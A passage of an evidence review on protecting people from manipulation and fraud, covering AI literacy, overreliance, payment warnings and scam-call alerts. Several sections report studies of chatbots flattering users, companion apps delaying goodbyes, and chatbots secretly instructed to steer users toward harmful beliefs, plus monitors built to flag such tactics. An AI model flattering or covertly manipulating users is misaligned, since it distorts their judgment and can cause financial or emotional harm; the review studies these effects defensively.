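States including New York and California are asking companies to remind users that companions are not real people, according to WUWM (2026), a public radio station in Milwaukee. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect such reminders to prevent manipulation. Participants in the goodbye experiment knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, and the appeals still worked. Nearly everyone in the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr knew this too, even without a label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels, including one that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", did not reduce a flattering chatbot's influence.

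The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They expect little benefit for people who deliberately choose to talk to a chatbot, and worry that repeated reminders could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. This seems plausible, since someone who confides only in a chatbot may feel lonelier each time they are reminded that nobody is there.

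This is an argument rather than a trial result, and the two researchers think reminders may still help in some situations if companies choose the wording and timing carefully. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence. Such a study would have to follow regular users for weeks and measure their distress and loneliness as well as their time on the app, because a reminder that drove people away from a companion might still leave them worse off.

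A notice about the app's methods might be more useful than one saying it is an AI. It could tell users that some companions try to delay them when they say goodbye, and that they can close the app without saying it. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in only 12% to 23% of the conversations they examined, but in a larger share of long ones. A heavy user who learned to leave without saying goodbye would never see these appeals and would not have to judge whether they were manipulative, just as someone who calls their bank back does not have to judge whether the original call was genuine. Leaving this way may feel rude, though, to someone who thinks of the companion as a friend.

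## Does AI literacy reduce overreliance on AI answers?

People can believe a chatbot's wrong answers even when it has no hidden instructions. Trials of AI literacy courses are mostly small, and their results conflict on whether the courses reduce this kind of overreliance. The courses still seem well suited to preventing it, because they explain what language models do well and badly.

### Two ways to misjudge an answer

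Researchers measure overreliance by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept the wrong advice. They also need to count how often people reject correct advice (underreliance), just as a test of scam detection needs to include honest messages.

Measuring overreliance also requires knowing how often people would make the same mistakes without the AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and participants from an online panel 75.5%. A comparison group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes but still made some, so the AI caused only some of the errors.

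*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the answers of 46 physicians with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64% of the time, but those who had been right adopted incorrect advice 35% of the time. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when overreliance is common.

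Underreliance on AI can be a more common mistake than overreliance. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students answering quiz questions with ChatGPT, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered incorrectly in 46 attempts (15% of the total), but followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only 13. A lesson that made these students more suspicious of AI could have lowered their scores.

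### A short text about ChatGPT's limits

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small Estonian trial that randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. The other gave only a general introduction to the chatbot. The 36 students in the analysis then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

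| | General text | Lesson on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Answers misjudged per 100, if the AI gets 50 right | 38 | 43 |
| Answers misjudged per 100, if the AI gets 90 right | 23 | 38 |

The last two rows apply the students' rates to 100 imaginary answers. Students who read the lesson did modestly better on the top row, but they also rejected almost twice as many right answers, so they misjudged more answers overall. This problem gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate, because there are more right answers to reject. ChatGPT makes fewer mistakes on school puzzles now than it did in October 2024, when the students took the test.

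With so few students, the lesson's effect on how often they accepted wrong answers could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru write that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their data can't rule one out. The increase in how often students rejected right answers is statistically significant, though it could be as small as 2 points. The researchers excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds, so the results don't show the effect on everyone assigned to it.

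The test may also have made the lesson look less effective than it was. Students who declined ChatGPT's recommendation had to choose from four other answers, so those who declined in order to solve the puzzle themselves could not select ChatGPT's answer if they found it was correct. Some rejections may therefore have been attempts to check the answer, which a good lesson should encourage.

### The French workshop

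In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a longer lesson in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

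Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers, but the pupils did not know this. The analysis compares 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
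| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop asked more follow-up questions, which is the clearest result. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, rating answers from good prompts as correct more often than answers from poor ones. Their final scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher, a respectable effect for two hours of teaching, although both groups scored only a little over half marks.

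The workshop may have made pupils warier of suggested prompts in general. They were better than the other group at telling good prompts from poor ones (d′ of 0.53 versus 0.28), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, wariness did them less harm than it did the Estonian students. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they kept it. Workshop pupils' scores did not drop when they did the same, apparently because they could write an adequate replacement, just as doubting a suspicious call does little harm to people who know how to check it.

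These results are less reliable than those of a randomized trial. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may have been better at science or had a better teacher. They also left out 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, because they missed the test. If these pupils tended to be weaker, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average. A test after two days also can't show whether the habits last.

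### Results from other short lessons

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru describe one by Chiang and Yin (2021), in which people read a short warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. They then relied less on the system when it was wrong. Chiang and Yin continued this work in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance* (2022). Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

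The results may differ because Chiang and Yin's text described a situation in which people should be suspicious. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives no such guidance, and the Estonian students may already have known it, since those who read the lesson did not report learning significantly more about the chatbot's limits. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that literacy programs could include reports on how a model is likely to behave, because the public can't easily interpret benchmark scores. Such reports would need frequent updates. The results may also differ because earlier studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust less than ChatGPT.

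Changing how people think about AI does not reliably change how they use it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) randomly assigned people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video made people more likely to believe that the models have mental capacities such as intentions. But a second experiment, with 604 people, found only "nuanced effects" on how much participants relied on a model's answers.

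### Why surveys disagree

Surveys seem to offer much more evidence, but their findings differ. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in which people who knew more about AI were less prone to both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than clinicians who were extremely familiar with it. Choosing the treatment the AI recommends is overreliance only when the recommendation is wrong.

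*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 American undergraduates and found that AI literacy predicted how they used AI for writing, but not how much. How much they used it depended on how useful and easy to use they thought it was. Hossain classified only 4.5% of the students as dependent.

Other research links AI literacy to overconfidence. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people of all skill levels overestimated how well they did with ChatGPT's help, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated the most. This need not contradict the other findings, because someone can check more answers than average and still trust the result too much.

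Overconfidence matters because people who feel sure have little reason to check. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that deliberately used a model that got most of the questions wrong. Without AI, people answered 27% correctly and admitted not knowing 44% of the time. With it, those figures dropped to 9% and 3%. Paying people for accuracy raised them only to 16% and 8%, so carelessness was not the whole problem. Such an inaccurate model makes this a harsh test, but it also makes the loss easy to see.

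None of these correlations can show what effect teaching has. Clinicians who know about machine learning may also be more experienced, and so have better reason to overrule a recommendation. Heavy users may learn about AI because they use it so much. When people rate their own literacy, confident people will probably rate both their literacy and their performance highly, so the two will be correlated even if knowledge has no effect on judgment.

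Self-ratings can also fail to measure the skills that matter. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems. Fan and colleagues report that the LLMimic lesson raised people's self-rated AI literacy, but their trust in AI fell only about as much as it did after the history video.

### Flattering answers

People often enjoy flattering answers, even though most would rather not receive wrong ones. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where members had voted that the writer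 was in the wrong.

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers describe this as promoting dependence, although people's intentions after one conversation are only weak evidence of what they will do over months.

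Some users recognise flattery and welcome it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. It found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings in about 10%. Some users considered sycophancy a legitimate form of therapy.

A warning lowers people's opinion of a flattering chatbot more than it lowers the chatbot's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, depending on the kind of trust, and willingness to return to it by 0.15 SD. It reduced people's belief that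 they were in the right by only 0.08 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The paper's title slightly overstates its finding. The researchers had decided in advance that a reduction of less than 0.15 SD would be too small to matter, but their data are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.19 SD. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, flattery increased people's belief that they were right by roughly 0.6 SD (calculated from the published margin of error), so even a 0.19 SD reduction from the banner would remove only about a third of that effect.

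Vanity may not be the only reason awareness offers limited protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices one of the two claims, the chatbot responds with evidence, and the user updates their belief.

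In the simulation, the chatbot has two facts to choose from, and each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. A neutral chatbot picks one at random, so 40% of the facts it mentions support the false claim. If the user has just voiced the false claim, a chatbot that flatters but never lies can mention a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The user then becomes more likely to repeat the false claim, and the chatbot supports it again.

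Chandra and colleagues simulated perfectly rational users, some who assumed that a chatbot was neutral and others who knew that it might flatter them. The informed users became 99% certain of a false claim much less often. But a chatbot that only selected true facts still misled them more often than a neutral one, and the risk rose the more it flattered them. When the chatbot could invent evidence, informed users were misled less often if it flattered them almost constantly than if it did so in up to half of its responses, because constant agreement was easy to detect. Real people aren't perfectly rational, so the exact rates mean little. But the simulation suggests that an awareness campaign could help many users and still fail to protect some who fully understood it.

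Users who consult a chatbot about a conflict might do better to ask it to make the other person's case. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Users can ask for this in one sentence, without first noticing any flattery. However, none of these experiments tested this approach, and people who want reassurance may not ask.

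### Answering before the AI does

Designers can also add cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a system might hide the AI's answer until users have committed to their own, or ask them why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an influential experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), such features reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did.

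People may treat an AI's explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Citations can mislead people in the same way. The physicians mentioned earlier adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% without one. As far as the published comparison shows, the researchers did not add citations at random, so the cited answers may have been more convincing in other ways. Still, lessons on looking for sources should also teach people to open them.

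Forcing people to think first does not always work either. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs meant to force thinking failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People who have their own answer may still give it up, as the physicians who abandoned correct answers did.

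These designs also make AI less pleasant to use. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Ghosh and colleagues tried to reduce this frustration in an experiment with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing a draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective design.

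Committing to an answer first also takes time. Hossain cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time people needed for professional writing tasks by about 37%. At that rate, a 30-minute task takes 19 minutes, and anyone who first spends more than 11 minutes on their own attempt would be quicker without the AI. People may accept the extra time for a diagnosis or a pension decision, but few would for a routine email. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most of these designs are for choices between right and wrong answers, and suit writing less well because writing requires uninterrupted flow.

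A lesson could teach the same habit of forming one's own view first, without any change to the software. Aydin's three-minute lesson taught this, but a quiz couldn't measure whether people went on to do it. The lesson takes time only once, and people can then save the effort for important questions, but they have to remember to do it. With a forcing design they don't have to remember, but it slows down every task it applies to. A hospital can require its staff to use one anyway, while someone at home who finds it annoying can switch to a chatbot that answers immediately.

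## Do interventions at the moment of decision work better?

A just-in-time intervention, such as a warning on a payment screen, reaches people at or just before a decision, so it depends less on their memory than a lesson does. Some well-designed interventions had large effects in experiments. Real fraud is a harder test because a criminal may have spent weeks preparing the victim to ignore the warning.

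### The argument for just-in-time education

Fernandes and colleagues favoured just-in-time education because they found that the effects of lessons fade. On this view, people should learn about mortgages when they are choosing one rather than at 15.

Newer trials did not confirm that the benefits of training fade, but an intervention at the moment of decision could help even people who remember what they learned. Someone may know that scammers create urgency and still not think of it while a caller is shouting about a frozen account.

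A large field experiment outside fraud supports the idea. UNSW BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* describes how a major Australian bank sent some customers a message immediately after each costly credit card transaction. The study covered 325,195 accounts over a year, including a control group that got no messages.

Unlike those customers, fraud victims often have someone trying to stop them from taking the bank's advice. For *Combating romance fraud* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined 60 confirmed romance frauds at six banks and payment firms. In 42% of the cases, victims gave misleading answers to their bank's questions, often under the fraudster's influence, and one produced fabricated documents. The review covered only cases in which the victim lost money, so the share is probably lower among all attempted frauds.

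### Warnings before a payment

A bank can warn customers before every transfer or only before those it assesses as risky. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) compared several designs in a simulated banking app. Nearly 9,000 British adults each considered three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent, and the researchers rewarded participants for refusing it and making the other two.

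The control version of the app already had warnings like those British banks were using. Other versions showed warnings mainly for risky payments, added text about how much the customer could lose, or added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment or saving it for later.

| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Made the honest payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
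| Ordinary warnings and buttons | 10% | About 43% |
| Warnings mainly for risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly for risky payments, and buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made the biggest difference. Text about possible losses reduced fraudulent payments by only 18% (about 4 percentage points) and had no effect on payments of the fake tax bill. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who fear legal trouble worry less about losing money.

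These figures also show how much of the improvement was general caution. If refusing a payment counts as calling it fake, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.95 with ordinary warnings and 1.1 with the buttons added, so the buttons alone mostly made people refuse more payments, both fake and genuine. Adding targeted warnings raised d′ to about 1.75, but the software had already classified the payments and told people the result, so the increase doesn't mean that people had become better judges.

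The simulated software seems to have flagged every fraud, and its less accurate version only added false alarms. Real banks miss many frauds, so the 4% is a best case. Participants also knew that some requests might be fraudulent, and nobody was on the phone urging them to pay. Akesson and colleagues chose a simulation because fraud is so rare that a live trial might need many millions of payments.

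Banks do have field data, but it is hard to interpret because an abandoned payment is not necessarily a prevented fraud. National Australia Bank (NAB) introduced alerts for suspicious payments in March 2023, and customers then abandoned more than A$100 million in payments linked to potential scams. Finextra reports that they abandoned A$26 million in one December. Some of that money was presumably going to honest sellers, since participants in the British experiment failed to complete 43% of the honest payments even with ordinary warnings.

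A fall in losses would be better evidence. NAB says its customers lost about 17% less to scams between October 2023 and March 2024 than in the same period a year earlier, although they reported about 10% more scams. The average loss per report therefore fell by roughly a quarter. This is encouraging, but the bank had also introduced several other measures, and there was no control group to show how much the alerts contributed.

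### Name checks and enforced delays

Some frauds depend on the victim believing that an account belongs to someone other than the fraudster. A name check compares the name the customer enters with the name registered to the account, and alerts the customer if they differ. The European Union requires this check for euro transfers, and a proposed regulation would extend it to all credit transfers, according to the OECD. The check is free for consumers and must take no more than a few seconds.

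Like calling back, a name check gives the payer information that doesn't come from the caller. The caller can claim to be from the tax office, but a bank supplies the account name. This makes the check useful against impersonation and altered invoices. It is less useful against romance fraud, where the victim may be happy to pay a supposed friend or business partner under that person's real name. A fraudster can also prepare an explanation for a mismatch, such as that the payment goes through an agent.

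The OECD calls name checks effective against both misdirected payments and this type of fraud. It is harder to establish how much fraud they prevent, because a customer who stops at a mismatch may have avoided paying a criminal or may have misspelt a legitimate payee's name.

An enforced delay goes further than a warning because the customer cannot dismiss it. The bank holds the payment for a period or until the customer has spoken to staff. Under Hong Kong's guidance, banks should first alert the customer and, if the customer still wants to pay, can consider temporarily halting the payment or involving the police.

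A delay removes the urgency that many scams rely on. It also gives the customer time to call a relative, which some scammers try to prevent by staying on the line. In one of the British romance cases, a customer tried to make five payments to the same new payee in a day. The amounts were fairly small, but the bank held the last two for review and prevented further losses.

A few hours may be enough to expose a fake police officer, but not to end a months-long relationship. Staff at one firm called a romance fraud victim 11 times over six weeks. In another case, an employee sent a customer case studies of similar frauds, and the customer had become suspicious by the time the employee called again. These conversations are more like personal tuition than a warning. They also have an advantage over any public course, because the employee knows what story the customer has heard and can help check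 it.

Other employees let obvious frauds through. One customer wanted to send cryptocurrency to Iraq for a partner who was supposedly in the military, and showed staff screenshots of their conversations. The firm intervened four times without recognising the fraud. Another customer made 15 international payments in a branch, totalling £190,000, to accounts in different names. Staff accepted the explanation that the money was for property and did not ask for documents.

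The FCA review shows how delays succeed and fail, but not how often, because it excluded frauds that firms had prevented entirely. British firms have a reason to improve because they must now repay many victims. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) credits this rule with reducing losses by an estimated £73 million a year.

### Alerts during a phone call

Phone companies can intervene earlier than banks, which usually see a fraud only when the customer tries to pay. In South Korea, KT offers a service that converts speech to text on the customer's phone and warns them if the conversation resembles a scam. *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance*, a review by the financial inclusion group CGAP, repeats KT's claim that the service prevented ₩16 billion in potential losses within two months of its launch in January 2025. KT also reports 90.3% accuracy on verified phishing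 calls.

The accuracy figure covers only calls that were scams, so it does not measure how often the service interrupts honest ones. The estimate of prevented losses depends on what people would have paid without a warning, which nobody observed. Other companies report how many warnings they have issued. SK Telecom, another Korean operator, issued 190,000 in the first month of its service, and Google Pay has shown more than 41 million. These counts measure reach, the lowest of the five rungs of evidence.

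In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how call alerts affect people. They trained a small language model on 571 Korean phone scams to predict what the scammer will say next. If the caller then says something very similar to the prediction, the listener has good reason to think the call follows a script.

In the experiment, 98 people listened to 40 lines from a caller posing as a prosecutor. One group got no alerts, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw ScriptMind's predictions at every stage. Participants rated their suspicion as the call went on, with higher scores meaning more suspicion:

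| Stage of the call | No alert | Single warning | ScriptMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller says the listener is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues report that the single warning did not differ significantly from no alert, and conclude that one-time alerts have only a temporary effect. Their scores give little support to that conclusion. After the warning at the fourth stage, the group that received it was almost as suspicious as the ScriptMind group through the remaining stages. The groups differed significantly at the last two stages, but most of that difference was between people who got either alert and people who got none. With about 33 people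 per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the single warning.

Participants knew that the call might be a scam, and the researchers measured suspicion but not whether anyone would have hung up or paid. The control group's suspicion fell from 5.23 to 4.43 after the request for financial information, which is when a victim most needs to stay suspicious. Both kinds of alert seem to have helped.

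False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than the wording of the alert. On average, three commercial language models wrongly flagged 24% of all test conversations as scams. If half of the test conversations were honest, as in the full dataset, the models flagged almost half of the honest ones. The best specially trained model did so in about 2%. But all the honest examples involved a police officer issuing a summons, so the false alarm rate for calls from dentists, relatives and real banks is unknown.

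### Monitors for chatbot conversations

Software can also monitor a chatbot for signs of manipulation. *AI Watchdog* describes a tool that displays an animated dog beside the chat. A separate language model checks each reply for five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. When it detects one, the dog barks and the user sees a question about the exchange.

The researchers tested it on 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained scripted manipulation, and participants made a choice after each of those ten. For example, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than a nearby alternative.

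| Group (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. Of the users given this warning, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those given no help. Making users write a reply before they could continue did not improve the result, so more friction isn't necessarily better.

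The experiment does not show that warnings during the chat work better than teaching beforehand. The dismissible warning did better than the simple briefing by 6.3 percentage points, but by my calculation from the published averages, the true difference could be from about 4 points in the briefing's favour to 17 in the warning's. The briefing also came only minutes before the chat, so its effect had hardly any time to fade.

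The warnings changed choices without making people better at spotting manipulation. Four fifths of all participants never used the button for reporting a suspicious message, and people who got warnings were no more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative. The benefit would probably not have shown up in a quiz on manipulation.

In the group with dismissible warnings, the software missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations. It also raised about 4 alarms on replies without scripted manipulation, nearly a third of all its alarms. The main result counts only manipulative suggestions, so it cannot show whether people also rejected more of the honest ones.

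Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect with a more detailed interface. They recruited 488 Americans to ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful belief, for example that they should take high risks. About half of the participants also used DISARM, which showed a compulsory notice and a short tutorial after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, DISARM labelled manipulative replies, and users could click to see the tactic, the exact words and the hidden aim.

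Participants moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief with DISARM, compared with 15.3 points without it, a reduction of 78%. The intent disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment achieved a smaller reduction, but the chatbots and topics were too different for a direct comparison. People with DISARM also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable. Even so, they pushed back in only about 60% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

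In DISARM, the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface had access to that plan. No product could count on such access. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two people who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. The 78% therefore estimates what disclosure could do if tactics were identified accurately, rather than what current software can do.

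The tool with the dog may have done better at detection because the manipulation in its experiment was cruder. The chatbot had to claim human memories, for instance, or describe one hotel at length and the other in a single plain sentence. A company that wanted to avoid detection would presumably be more subtle. Neither experiment included a group that talked to an honest chatbot, so we don't know how much good advice people would reject because of a false alarm.

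### Why warnings stop working

People get used to warnings they see often. In the British payment experiment, text about possible losses reduced fraud when the fraudulent request came first, but had no significant effect when it came last, after only two other payments. The buttons for cancelling or postponing a payment remained effective. With targeted warnings and buttons, 1% of participants made the fraudulent payment when it came last, compared with 18% of the control group.

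Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for Britain's payments regulator, therefore recommends considering fewer warnings, aimed at the riskiest payments. Changing how a warning looks can also slow habituation, according to research cited by *AI Watchdog*. The Paypers reports that in a survey for Tunic Pay, a company that sells fraud prevention, only 33% of British adults said they read warnings before paying. Tunic Pay benefits if existing warnings look ineffective, but even if the true figure were much higher, many customers would still pay without reading them.

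False alarms make this worse, and they are hard to avoid because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Even if its software flags 90 of the frauds and only 1% of the honest payments, it will flag almost 10,000 honest payments, so about 99% of its warnings will be false alarms. A customer who makes 200 payments a year would see about two warnings, compared with 200 if every payment triggered one, which is a strong argument for targeting. But both warnings would almost certainly be wrong, and the customer would learn that warnings don't mean much.

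With enforced pauses, false alarms also take up staff time. If each flagged payment required a ten-minute call, the bank would spend nearly 19 hours on the phone for every fraud it flagged. At £30 an hour, that is about £560. Police estimate the average loss to romance fraud at £11,222, so calls about frauds of that size would be worthwhile even if they saved only one victim in twenty. Calls about a £200 pair of concert tickets would not be worthwhile. The calculation does not include the inconvenience to 10,000 honest customers, some of whom might miss a deadline.

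Criminals can also prepare victims for warnings or avoid triggering them. Kim and colleagues describe how a fake prosecutor can respond to an alert with legal threats and forged court documents. A scammer who tells the victim to expect questions from the bank may seem more credible when the bank asks them. Fraudsters in the British romance cases often started with small payments, which made the payee look familiar to the bank, so later transfers were less likely to raise an alarm.

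Even without coaching, a warning on the payment screen may come too late. Axiom Economics cites research suggesting that people at this stage may already feel committed and want to finish quickly. Warning buyers while they are looking at the advertisement may work better, but a bank cannot do that on somebody else's marketplace.

The last problem is coverage. A bank's alert protects only its own customers, and some fraudsters tell victims to open an account elsewhere. CGAP notes that monitoring often misses encrypted apps such as WhatsApp, and that tools limited to one phone network or one type of message have limited effect. A chatbot monitor helps only people who install it and let it read conversations that may be private.

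*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes an assistant for text messages that imitates a scammer, so that users can compare its replies with those of the person they are talking to. The assistant improved scam detection, but the people most at risk were often the least receptive to help from AI. A bank can avoid this problem by building protection into every account.

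### Is good timing enough?

Two earlier results are only weak evidence against just-in-time education, because neither intervention was well timed for the decision it was meant to improve. Lessons shown straight after people failed a simulated phishing test did little, but they often came weeks before the next test. Text reminders in Uganda, which helped only trained users, did not arrive during a scam call.

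The payment experiment is better evidence that warning people at the right moment is not enough. Every version of the app could warn people just before they paid, yet 22% of those who saw the ordinary warnings still made the fraudulent payment. The largest improvement came from giving people an easy way to stop, a "save for later" button. Someone who doubts a payment may not want to confront a pushy seller, but can press the button without explaining anything.

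The *AI Watchdog* and ScriptMind experiments suggest that relevance helps too, since their alerts referred to what the chatbot or caller had just said. Neither experiment compared these alerts with equally frequent general warnings, so this remains a guess. A related trial registered by researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, is designed to compare general tips, tips about the particular scam and a visual warning, all shown just before people confirm a payment.

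Education and warnings might also work better together. A public campaign could teach one rule that applies to almost any coached fraud: *if somebody tells you to lie to your bank, they are stealing from you.* A victim who had heard the rule might recognise the coaching as a warning sign, and the bank could repeat it on the payment screen.

None of the trials described above tested this rule. A bank could test it by comparing customers' confirmed losses, using the design suggested earlier for chatbot warnings, which separates the effect of a lesson from that of a reminder.

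For now, the evidence for the three approaches differs in kind as well as in strength:

| | Advance education | Just-in-time warnings | Enforced pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Anyone who attends a lesson or sees a campaign, whatever bank or app they use | Users of a particular bank, phone service or app | Customers whose payments the bank flags |
| **Persistence** | Short lessons often fade within months, but long school courses on finance had effects for up to nine years | No need to remember a lesson, but people get used to repeated warnings | Lasts as long as the bank keeps the rule, since customers cannot dismiss it |
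| **Evidence on real losses** | One large randomized trial, in Uganda, with fewer self-reported victims | Company figures without control groups | Individual cases of prevented losses, but no trial |
| **Main failure** | People don't think of the lesson under pressure | People click through, sometimes because a scammer has prepared them | The bank misses the fraud, or the victim misleads its staff |

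## How much harm could a national program prevent, compared with rules for companies?

A trial measures what a program does for the people in it. A government also needs to know how many people would take part, how much they stand to lose and how long the effect would last. Five numbers give a rough estimate of what a national program could save in a year:

harm prevented = people at risk × share who complete the program × fall in their chance of loss × average loss × share of the effect that lasts

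Because the formula multiplies these numbers, a single low one is enough to make the result small.

### The Ugandan projection

Bird and Mazer estimated what their audio game would save if they offered it to all 11.4 million mobile money users they could reach in Uganda. They assume that 72.7% would complete it, about the same share as in the trial, and that the average fraud costs $22. As before, dividing the trial's effect of 1.4 percentage points by the share who complete the game (0.727) gives the effect on those people, about 1.9 points. With no allowance for fading, the formula gives:

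11.4 million × 0.727 × 0.0193 × $22 × 1 ≈ $3.5 million

That is 160,000 frauds prevented a year, the lower end of Bird and Mazer's range. The upper end is 205,000 frauds and $4.5 million, which requires an effect of 1.8 percentage points across all 11.4 million users. The trial implies an effect of about that size only for people who opted in, so the lower figure is better supported.

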